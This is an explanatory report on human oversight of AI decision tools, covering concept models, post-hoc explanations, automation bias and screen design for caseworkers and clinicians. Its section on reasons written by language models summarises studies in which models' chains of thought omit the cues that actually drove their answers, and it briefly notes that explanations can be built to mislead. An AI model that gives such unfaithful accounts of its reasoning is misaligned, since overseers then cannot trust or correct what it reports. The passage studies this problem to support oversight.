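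People who edit a model also disagree about what to change. When seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model, five thought it made sense that applicants with almost no debt were riskier, since they may have little experience with credit. Two of the five raised these applicants' scores anyway, and another wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant warned that whoever controls the model could add any relationship they wanted.

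This evaluation showed that people could use the tool and liked it, but not that patients or borrowers did better afterwards. An organisation that allows edits should therefore decide who may make them and who must approve them. It should also test the edited model on cases the editor hasn't seen.

### Correcting a concept instead of the answer

Curves don't help with an X-ray, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. A concept bottleneck model divides the task into two steps. A neural network g first looks at the image x and predicts named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "narrowed joint space". A smaller model f then predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

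prediction = f(g(x))

If a radiologist sees that a "bone spur" the model detected is only a flaw in the image, she can switch that concept off, and the model recalculates the grade. She can see which concepts the model used but not how the network found them, so the model is only partly interpretable.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on knee X-rays, using a model that graded arthritis from 0 to 3. When they corrected two concepts per X-ray, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. However, they made these corrections by copying the right values from the dataset, not by asking a radiologist.

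Strengthening correct concepts can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a procedure that automatically strengthened the concepts listed as present in photographs of birds. It corrected 61% of the model's errors but made 10% of its correct answers wrong. These figures are in effect a correction rate and a false override rate. Overall, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%.

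Corrections by real people have helped less. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. Seven of them made 93 changes to concepts, but only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The low number of altered diagnoses is more informative, because it suggests that the model gave little weight to the features the doctors cared about.

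*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments, with 705 people. Participants judged either whether an email was fraudulent or which of two species a sparrow belonged to, and the model was right in eight cases out of ten.

| What participants saw | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
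| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Among those who did in the sparrow task, accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone. People who use such a feature may be more motivated, which could explain the difference. The same comparison showed no gain in the email task.

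The kind of concept may explain the difference. "Striped chest" is easy to check, while "operational tone" in an email is a matter of opinion. Sparrow participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, while email participants changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones. At those rates, the email participants added more mistakes than they removed if more than about 71% of the concepts were right to begin with. An organisation that wants experts to correct concepts should therefore choose ones that two experts would usually agree on.

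These models can also have a problem called leakage. The first network produces a number for each concept, say 0.83 for "bone spur", and during training it can learn to encode other information about the image in the exact value. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that this makes the model's reasoning hard for the people overseeing it to understand. If the radiologist replaces 0.83 with 1, she also erases that other information. Koh and colleagues saw something like this in a model they had trained mainly to get the final answer right. Giving it the true concepts slightly increased its error.

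*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is often necessary, because a list of concepts is rarely complete and a model that can use nothing else will be less accurate. The paper also argues that there is no conclusive evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable, and proposes training models so that leakage does not interfere with corrections. This is a reasonable aim for a developer, but the radiologist still can't read the leaked information. A hospital should at least test whether correcting concepts improves the model's answers before asking doctors to make corrections.

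### Explaining a model nobody can read

Post-hoc methods test how a black-box model responds to changed inputs, without altering the model. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 50% risk of default for a loan applicant who has a debt and has missed a payment.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| No debt | 10% | 20% |
| Debt | 30% | 50% |

Compared with an applicant who has neither, she has 40 extra points of risk, and the loan officer wants to know how much of this comes from the debt. Shapley values, which come from the economist Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the gains of a joint effort, answer this by adding the facts one at a time in every possible order:

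1. Add the debt first. The risk rises from 10% to 30%, so the debt gets 20 points. The missed payment then takes it from 30% to 50% and also gets 20.
2. Add the missed payment first. The risk rises from 10% to 20%, so the missed payment gets 10 points. The debt then takes it from 20% to 50% and gets 30.
3. Average the two orders. The debt gets 25 points and the missed payment 15.

The two values always add up to the 40 points that need explaining. With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

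LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a small, readable model around one case. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the black box on each, and counts the copies closest to the original more heavily. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

With two facts, there are only four possible copies. Suppose LIME gives the applicant herself a weight of 1, each copy with one fact changed a weight of ½, and the copy with both changed a weight of ¼. The best-fitting sum then attributes about 27 points to the debt and about 17 to the missed payment. These add up to more than 40 because a plain sum can't reproduce the extra risk when the two occur together.

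### Where post-hoc explanations go wrong

Different methods can therefore give different explanations of the same output. Two cruder methods show why. One removes each fact from the applicant's file on its own, and the other adds each fact on its own to a clean file.

| Method | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one fact from her file | 30 | 20 |
| Add one fact to a clean file | 20 | 10 |
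| Shapley values | 25 | 15 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 27 | 17 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. But her risk would fall by 30 points if she paid off the debt, so a loan officer who took the Shapley value of 25 as the size of that drop would be wrong. With three or more inputs, the methods can also rank different inputs as most important.

Even a single method gives different answers for different points of comparison. Suppose the bank's applicants are split evenly among the four groups, and the bank compares this applicant's risk with the average of 27.5%. The Shapley values are then 13.75 percentage points for the debt and 8.75 for the missed payment. Methods that alter inputs may also test the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job.

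A more serious problem is an explanation that misstates what the model did. Some methods train a second, simpler model to imitate the black box and present that model as the explanation. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because nobody would need the black box if the two always matched. Even a good match doesn't show that the two models use the same inputs. Her example is a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the US data she has studied, so an imitation could predict nearly the same results from race, and a defendant could be wrongly told that he scored high because he is black. In her view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, depended on race.

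Explanations can also be accurate but nearly useless. A common method for images is a saliency map, which highlights the areas that influenced the answer. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". The maps show which areas mattered but not how the network used them. Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can also design the model or the explanation to mislead.

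Rudin's argument is strongest against imitation models. It doesn't apply to a counterfactual explanation such as "without the debt, the model would have given you 20%", which anyone with access to the black box can check by running it again without the debt. Such an explanation can be exactly right about the model while leaving most of the calculation unexplained.

### Reasons written by a language model

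A caseworker may now ask a language model to read a claimant's file and recommend a decision, and the model will give reasons in fluent English. Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads to the answer. These reasons and steps are faithful if they describe how the model produced the answer. A language model can write a convincing justification for almost any answer, so their faithfulness has to be tested.

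*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews the early tests of whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues added a hint at a wrong answer to the question, or reordered the multiple-choice options. The models' answers changed, but their stated reasoning did not mention the cause. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself, for instance by inserting mistakes or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the written steps probably didn't produce it.

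Newer models do better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, planted cues in questions from a general knowledge test and looked at cases where the cue influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through problems at length), described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. A reader of R1's reasoning would still have missed the cue's influence in about four cases out of ten.

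Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for signs such as a model arguing for the same answer to two opposite questions. If a model argues for "yes" both when asked whether claim A is riskier than claim B and when asked the reverse, at least one of its arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. Reasoning models were again more faithful, though not entirely.

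Both studies tested models from early 2025, so their figures may be too pessimistic for current ones, but the basic problem remains. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes later work showing that reasoning can look faithful and still omit key factors, and that model families differ sharply in this. *Position* (August 2026) still holds that a chain of thought may not match the process behind the answer. It proposes training models to be more consistent, using a test that an office could also run. The test changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the stated reason for flagging a claim is a second salary, the office can delete that salary from a copy of the file and run the model again.

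The caseworker can still use the model's stated reason as a lead, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. If the model cites a second salary on page four, she can check that page, and what she finds there is evidence whether or not it influenced the model. But she can't conclude that the model ignored the claimant's nationality just because its stated reasons don't mention it.

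### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

Rudin thinks organisations should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model does as well, which she believes is nearly everywhere. Part of her case concerns whether explanations are faithful to the model. She also argues that experts can't combine a risk score with outside information if they don't know what the score includes. The COMPAS score, for example, doesn't account for how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

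Complicated models also create more opportunities for mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, assuming the errors are independent. A judge needs only a minute to check three rules about age and prior offences.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are always less accurate, at least for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning. The three-rule list above had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, yet an interpretable model performed just as well and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came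 from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and fixing them.

She also offers a theoretical reason. Data are finite, so many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. A readable model is therefore worth looking for, though the search may fail on a particular dataset.

The numerical comparisons mostly support her view for tabular data but are more mixed for images. The first two rows below come from Caruana and colleagues, whose black box combined many small models. The last two come from Koh and colleagues, who used standard neural networks.

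| Task and measure | Readable or partly readable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia, AUC (higher is better) | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital, AUC (higher is better) | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Arthritis grade from X-rays, error (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Bird species from photographs, share wrong | 19.9% | 17.5% |

These comparisons date from 2020 or earlier. Both black boxes and readable models have improved since, though readable models have not improved on every task. The 2026 concept model classified 76.5% of the bird photographs correctly before any corrections, compared with 82.5% for the black box in 2020, although their developers trained them under different conditions. On text, Bogani and colleagues' model classified 92.3% of test emails correctly using just six concepts. That is impressive for so few concepts, but measuring the accuracy lost by using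 them would require a comparison with an unrestricted model on the same emails. For open-ended work such as summarising a claimant's file, no fully readable model can replace a large language model.

Rudin's claim is also harder to test on images because she defines "interpretable" broadly. She includes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads and feathers from its training images. An expert can see which parts the network matched, but a deep network still calculates how similar they are, so only the last step is readable, as in a concept bottleneck model.

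Other objections are that a company can't easily charge for each use of a model that fits on an index card, that a hospital may not employ anyone who can build one, and that secrecy stops applicants from gaming the score. Rudin replies to the last that a good score should reward real improvement, such as paying debts on time. That works for credit but is less convincing for benefit fraud, where people could use a published rule to learn which amounts to stay below. The hospital's lack of staff is a real obstacle, but it is a reason to train people or share models between hospitals, and it doesn't show that the black box is better.

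A readable model is sometimes less accurate. In the 1990s pneumonia project, the researchers chose logistic regression even though its AUC on one of the datasets was 0.77 instead of 0.86 and it would have misjudged more patients. They feared errors they couldn't see in a less readable model. Twenty years later, additive models were as accurate as the best black boxes on another of the project's datasets, so the choice had depended partly on the methods available at the time.

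Rudin proposes two rules for such choices. The stricter rule bans a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule requires anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to defend, because it makes the organisation try a readable model and lets everyone see what the black box adds. It also suits images and text, where there is often no interpretable model that could replace the black box.

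For a benefits office with tabular data, an interpretable model may be worth a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a black box is right in 91% of claims and an interpretable model in 90%. If caseworkers correct 40% of the black box's errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct decisions, the rates used earlier, its accuracy after review is 90.05%. With the same false override rate, the interpretable model does better if caseworkers correct more than 45.5% of its errors. The office would have to measure whether they do, since people can read a model and still miss its mistakes.

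## Show the output so that its errors can be seen

The design of the screen also affects how often a caseworker accepts a wrong score. Its designers have to decide whether to show the caseworker the reasons for an output, a confidence level or the evidence behind it. They also decide whether she judges the case before seeing the output, and whether the system makes a recommendation. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but often on people recruited online, who may behave differently from professionals.

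### How far experts follow a wrong suggestion

The mammogram experiment mentioned earlier measured how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a professional. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested rating was right on all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

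| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives the correction rates. The radiologists also overrode nearly one in five correct suggestions. Without review, the suggestions were correct for 70% of the 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, accuracy after review comes to 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group, whose members averaged more than 15 years of experience according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), improved on the suggestions, and only slightly. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though the screen could also display a heatmap of the image.

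The suggestions did not come from a real product, and 30% of them were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore warns against applying the figures directly to practice. Every mammogram the radiologists rated also came with a suggestion, so part of each gap may reflect how much the right suggestions helped.

### Reasons beside the answer

An obvious remedy is to show the expert why the system made its suggestion. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested this with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug she picked. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation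 and twelve with one. The researchers deliberately made a third of the recommendations wrong and varied the explanation.

| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, empty explanation (it "used diagnosis codes") | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
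| Wrong recommendation, relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

The four facts produced the lowest score, the only one significantly below the score without a recommendation. But the scores did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation, so the experiment doesn't prove that such facts are worse than no explanation. It does show that explanations failed to protect the clinicians from bad advice. Correct recommendations raised the score only to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance, so bad advice lowered the clinicians' scores more than good advice raised them.

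A few true facts from a patient's file can make the wrong drug look well chosen. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, although guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients. To catch this error, a clinician has to think of the heart disease, and a list of facts supporting the recommendation may draw her attention away from it.

Hospital clinicians did no better with heatmaps. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge what had caused patients' respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They were also shown AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased, and half the clinicians saw heatmaps as well.

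| Model | Change in accuracy, no heatmap | Change in accuracy, heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. A clinician could in principle have noticed that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, but she had to work out what the coloured area meant and what it implied about the model while diagnosing a patient. The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a fair amount or not at all.

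The same pattern appears in a test described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review. When 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The review rates only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight found that 118 people who were not medical experts understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations better than two other kinds, but liking an explanation does not mean that it helps someone catch an error.

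Some studies report that explanations make professionals more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one, but its participants saw only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, an explanation would appear successful even if it made people accept all advice, right or wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

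In the benefits office, such an explanation could raise overall accuracy even though caseworkers catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose it makes them more accepting of the model's outputs, so that their correction rate falls from 40% to 30% and their false override rate from 5% to 3%. Among 10,000 claims, they now overturn 270 correct outputs instead of 450, and accuracy rises from 89.5% to 90.3%. But they also let 700 of the model's errors through instead of 600. An evaluation of the display based only on overall accuracy would miss the 100 additional people left with an uncorrected error.

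### Make the answer cheaper to check than to work out

The explanations that failed gave experts information about the model, but to catch an error, an expert needs to know whether the answer is true. Some explanations can show her this quickly.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to test when explanations help people catch an AI's errors. In five online experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. In large mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a line takes much less effort than solving the maze. The route made little difference in small mazes, which people could solve unaided. Explanations that were hard to read also helped less. The researchers conclude that people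 weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, and rely on the AI when the effort is too great.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld go further in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most don't. A clinician can't tell from a heatmap over a lung whether the patient has pneumonia, so the heatmap fails their test. But if a system flags a second salary in a benefits claim and shows the payslip next to the claimant's details, the caseworker can compare the names in seconds instead of reading a 40-page file.

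Source evidence of this kind lets the caseworker confirm what the system found, but does not show what it overlooked. If the payslip on page four is genuine but the letter on page 31 shows that the job ended in January, a link to page four will make the wrong output look verified. The screen should therefore also show which documents the system did not or could not read.

Even when an error is easy to check, a professional won't necessarily correct it either. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with five answers, each marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. If four were correct, the fair grade was 8, so the proposal was three points too harsh. If only one was correct, the fair grade was 2,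 so it was three points too lenient. The teachers' grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair one on average, depending on the version.

### What the AI label changes

The Greek experiment mainly tested whether the stated source of a proposed grade affected teachers' decisions. Half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and half that an algorithm had. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who saw the AI label ended up 0.3 points further from the fair grade than those who saw the human label, a 22% larger gap. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The margin of error for lenient grades includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but an analysis that combined the two scenarios did find that the label's effect differed between them.

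Harsh errors, such as wrongly stopped payments, matter most in the benefits office. If the result carries over, caseworkers there may challenge these errors less readily because a machine made them.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers saw a strict algorithm as more competent. This explanation is weakly supported, because the teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after they had graded. They also rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both scenarios. The paper has much better evidence that the label matters than it has about why.

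Among Danish doctors, an AI label had the opposite effect. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, surveyed 372 primary care physicians from more than a fifth of the country's clinics. The physicians estimated the chance that each of six invented patients had a urinary tract infection, then saw a test result and estimated it again. Some saw results from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine, and others saw results from a hypothetical AI tool with the same accuracy. The dipstick results moved estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI results moved them by 7.6 points less.

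Physicians varied around this average. About 34% of those in the AI group largely ignored the tool, changing their estimates by less than three points in most cases, while only 7% ignored the dipstick. Physicians who ignored the AI tool tended to be sceptical of it and complain that they couldn't see how it worked. Those who used it were more likely to recognise that it drew on more data than they had.

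The two experiments compared AI with different things. A teacher may have good reason to question a colleague's harsh grade, while a doctor has used dipsticks for years. The AI label alone evidently doesn't make everyone trust or distrust a result, so removing it wouldn't reliably fix either problem. It would also take away information the overseer needs, since algorithms and colleagues make different kinds of mistakes.

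An office also cannot assume that staff who know about AI will react to it better. In Greece, the effect of the label on harsh grades was clearest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, though the differences between groups were uncertain. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in 5% of cases, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity were less accurate and more confident.

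### Confidence levels and warnings

The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence score to help operators judge how reliable an output is. The score can help only if it is lower when the system is more likely to be wrong. In the antidepressant study, the screen showed every top recommendation with a 70 to 80% chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months. A clinician who trusted that number could not tell good recommendations from bad ones.

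Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people recruited online to predict strangers' incomes. When the screen showed the AI's confidence, people followed it more on confident predictions and less on doubtful ones, as they should. Their accuracy didn't improve, because they had little to contribute on the doubtful cases. This matches the fact-checking experiment described earlier.

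A model's confidence score seems more useful for choosing which cases an expert reviews than for showing to the expert. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants were more positive about reviewing borderline tests and looking for the AI's typical mistakes than about rechecking everything. An office that routes cases by confidence could leave the score off the screen.

A percentage can also be hard to interpret. The test result in the Danish study had a sensitivity of 80%, so it was positive for 80% of infected patients, and a specificity of 60%, so it was negative for 60% of the others. The effect of a result on the odds of infection follows directly:

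- A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.40 = 2.
- A negative result multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3.

For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises the chance to 67% and a negative one lowers it to 25%, so the negative result is more informative. Physicians took account of this with the dipstick, which they knew from practice, but treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative. They were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after an identical dipstick result. A screen could show them "50% before, 25% after", although the experiment didn't test such a display.

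General warnings are easy to give, but it is unclear how much they help. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of the participants who had received a warning reported noticing errors in the AI's results, against 81.6% of the others. Noticing that a system makes errors is easier than catching a particular one, and a general warning doesn't show the overseer which case to reopen.

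### Judging before seeing the output

An expert who has seen an answer may find it hard to judge the case as if she hadn't. The Transmitter (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it did students'. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Asking experts whether the output sways them is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

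One way to limit this influence is to make the expert commit to an answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes a person think before accepting a suggestion. They asked 199 online participants to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with screens that simply showed a suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it.

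Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An office that chooses its screen by staff survey may therefore pick the one that helps staff catch the fewest errors. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't.

With professionals, answering first had a mixed effect. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before they saw the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A first judgement can protect against a bad suggestion, but it also gives the expert a position to defend. The study was too small to show which effect would be larger in a given clinic.

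More recent medical studies often collect a first judgement too, usually to measure how much the AI changes it. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians planned treatment for 200 scenarios and then saw an AI recommendation. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The AI's advice improved the ratings of 25.5% of plans and worsened those of 3.0%. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) used a similar before-and-after design with 50 US physicians. Neither study can show that judging first helps, because neither compared it with seeing the AI's advice from the start.

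First judgements also take time. If each one takes ten minutes, 10,000 claims would need nearly 1,700 extra hours, roughly a year's work for one caseworker. An office could instead ask for them only on claims where the model recommends stopping a payment, or on a random sample.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that the fluent, confident language of these models makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

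Experiments show that doctors follow wrong advice from such models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic scores averaged about 73%, compared with about 85% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors. The trial was small and used a model that is now old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but nothing in the result suggests that doctors would be better at spotting those that remain.

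In the guideline study, physicians relied on the AI most in the cases they were least equipped to check, which may be where the danger is greatest. They kept their own plan in 22.1% of the familiar clinic cases but in only 7.5% of the specialist ones. Changing their plans helped in the specialist cases because the advice was mostly good, and guideline adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. For these cases, the screen should show the guideline passage itself, with its date and country, so that physicians can at least see when advice rests on an old or foreign rule.

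Hedged wording can also help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a simulated AI search engine. When the answers included first-person expressions of doubt, participants agreed with them less and answered more accurately. The participants were members of the public, but a doctor who reads the same phrase on every answer would probably soon stop noticing it.

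### Recommend an answer, or only set out the evidence

A system can also show an expert the evidence without recommending an answer. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it evaluative AI. The expert picks a possible answer, such as "this claim contains an error", and the system lists the evidence for and against it. She can then do the same for another possible answer.

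One way to calculate the list is to ask how much more common a fact is when the answer is true than when it is false. Suppose 10% of claims contain an error, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the system finds three facts in a file:

| Fact | Effect on the odds of an error |
|---|---|
| A second salary matches the claimant | × 20 |
| The claimant moved recently | × 2 |
| Rent receipts match the claim | × ½ |

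If the three facts are independent, the odds become 20 to 9, or a 69% chance of an error. The caseworker sees that the salary belongs to a man with the same surname, which she could not have seen from a score of 69 alone, and removes it. The other two facts cancel each other out, so the chance falls back to 10%.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a display of this kind in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than with an ordinary recommendation, but they also rejected good advice slightly more often. It is unclear whether professionals would show the same gain, and they would have to read more for every case.

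Output without a recommendation also influences the expert. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares critical care physicians who saw different types of AI information with others who had no AI. It records whether they chose treatments the AI had mentioned, treatments close to the mentioned ones on a grid, or something else. This measures influence better than counting accepted recommendations, because a doctor who rejects a proposed dose may still choose one closer to it than she would have alone.

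A list of evidence can also make people count the same fact twice, as radiologists did with CheXpert. Telling experts what the model has used is evidently not enough to prevent this. In a second part of the Danish experiment, physicians saw both the AI's result and the dipstick's. Some saw a prominent statement on the screen that the AI had already used the dipstick result, but they changed their estimates almost as much as physicians who believed that the two results were independent.

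Huang and colleagues see two ways to prevent double counting. The tool can combine all the signals and hide the separate results, or it can report only what the physician doesn't already know. Hiding the separate results would also prevent the caseworker from spotting the stranger's salary. Reporting only new information still lets her check, but the designer has to know what information she already has. A display that recalculates the total when she removes a fact avoids some of this trade-off, since she no longer has to combine the information in her head.

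### Displays for three kinds of decision

For a quick check, such as whether a payslip belongs to the claimant, the screen should show the output next to the source needed to check it and highlight the fields to compare. General reasons and confidence scores can go behind a button. The best direct evidence for this comes from online participants solving mazes, and the example of the Greek teachers suggests that professionals may leave even an obvious error partly uncorrected. It may help to require a small step, such as having the caseworker type the name on the payslip before the system's conclusion appears. This would take a few seconds instead of ten minutes, but an office should test it before relying on it.

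When an expert judgement is slow, such as choosing a drug or reading a scan, the expert has time to record a provisional answer before seeing the system's output. She then sees the output together with the evidence against it, and can remove facts she knows are wrong. This order makes most sense where accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the veterinary radiologists became less willing to accept either. It could do harm if the model is far more accurate than the expert. A heatmap or a list of important features can stay if experts want it, but nobody should count it as a safeguard.

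Errors are hardest to see in a forecast. If a model puts the chance that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years at 40%, a parole officer can't check this until the three years have passed, and no explanation can show her that it is right. The screen can still show her the track record for similar scores ("of 100 people with this score, 40 were arrested again within three years"), the data the model used, and what it left out. She can then confirm that the inputs are correct and consider a job offer that wasn't in the data. She should record her own estimate before seeing the model's, mainly so that the office can later compare both with what happened. If her estimates are no better than the model's even in cases where she knew something extra, a new screen is unlikely to help, and her time is better spent checking the inputs.

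## Give the overseer information, time and authority

A well-designed screen is little help to caseworkers who have no time to look at it or who get into trouble for disagreeing with the program. These conditions vary widely between workplaces, and so does how often staff overrule the program. Child-protection staff in Pennsylvania often departed from scores that a technical fault had distorted, while clerks in Polish job centres accepted more than 99% of their program's results.

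### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

People who suspect child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, can call a hotline. A call worker then decides whether to screen the case in, which means sending an investigator to the family, or screen it out. In August 2016, the county gave its call workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores cases from 1 to 20.

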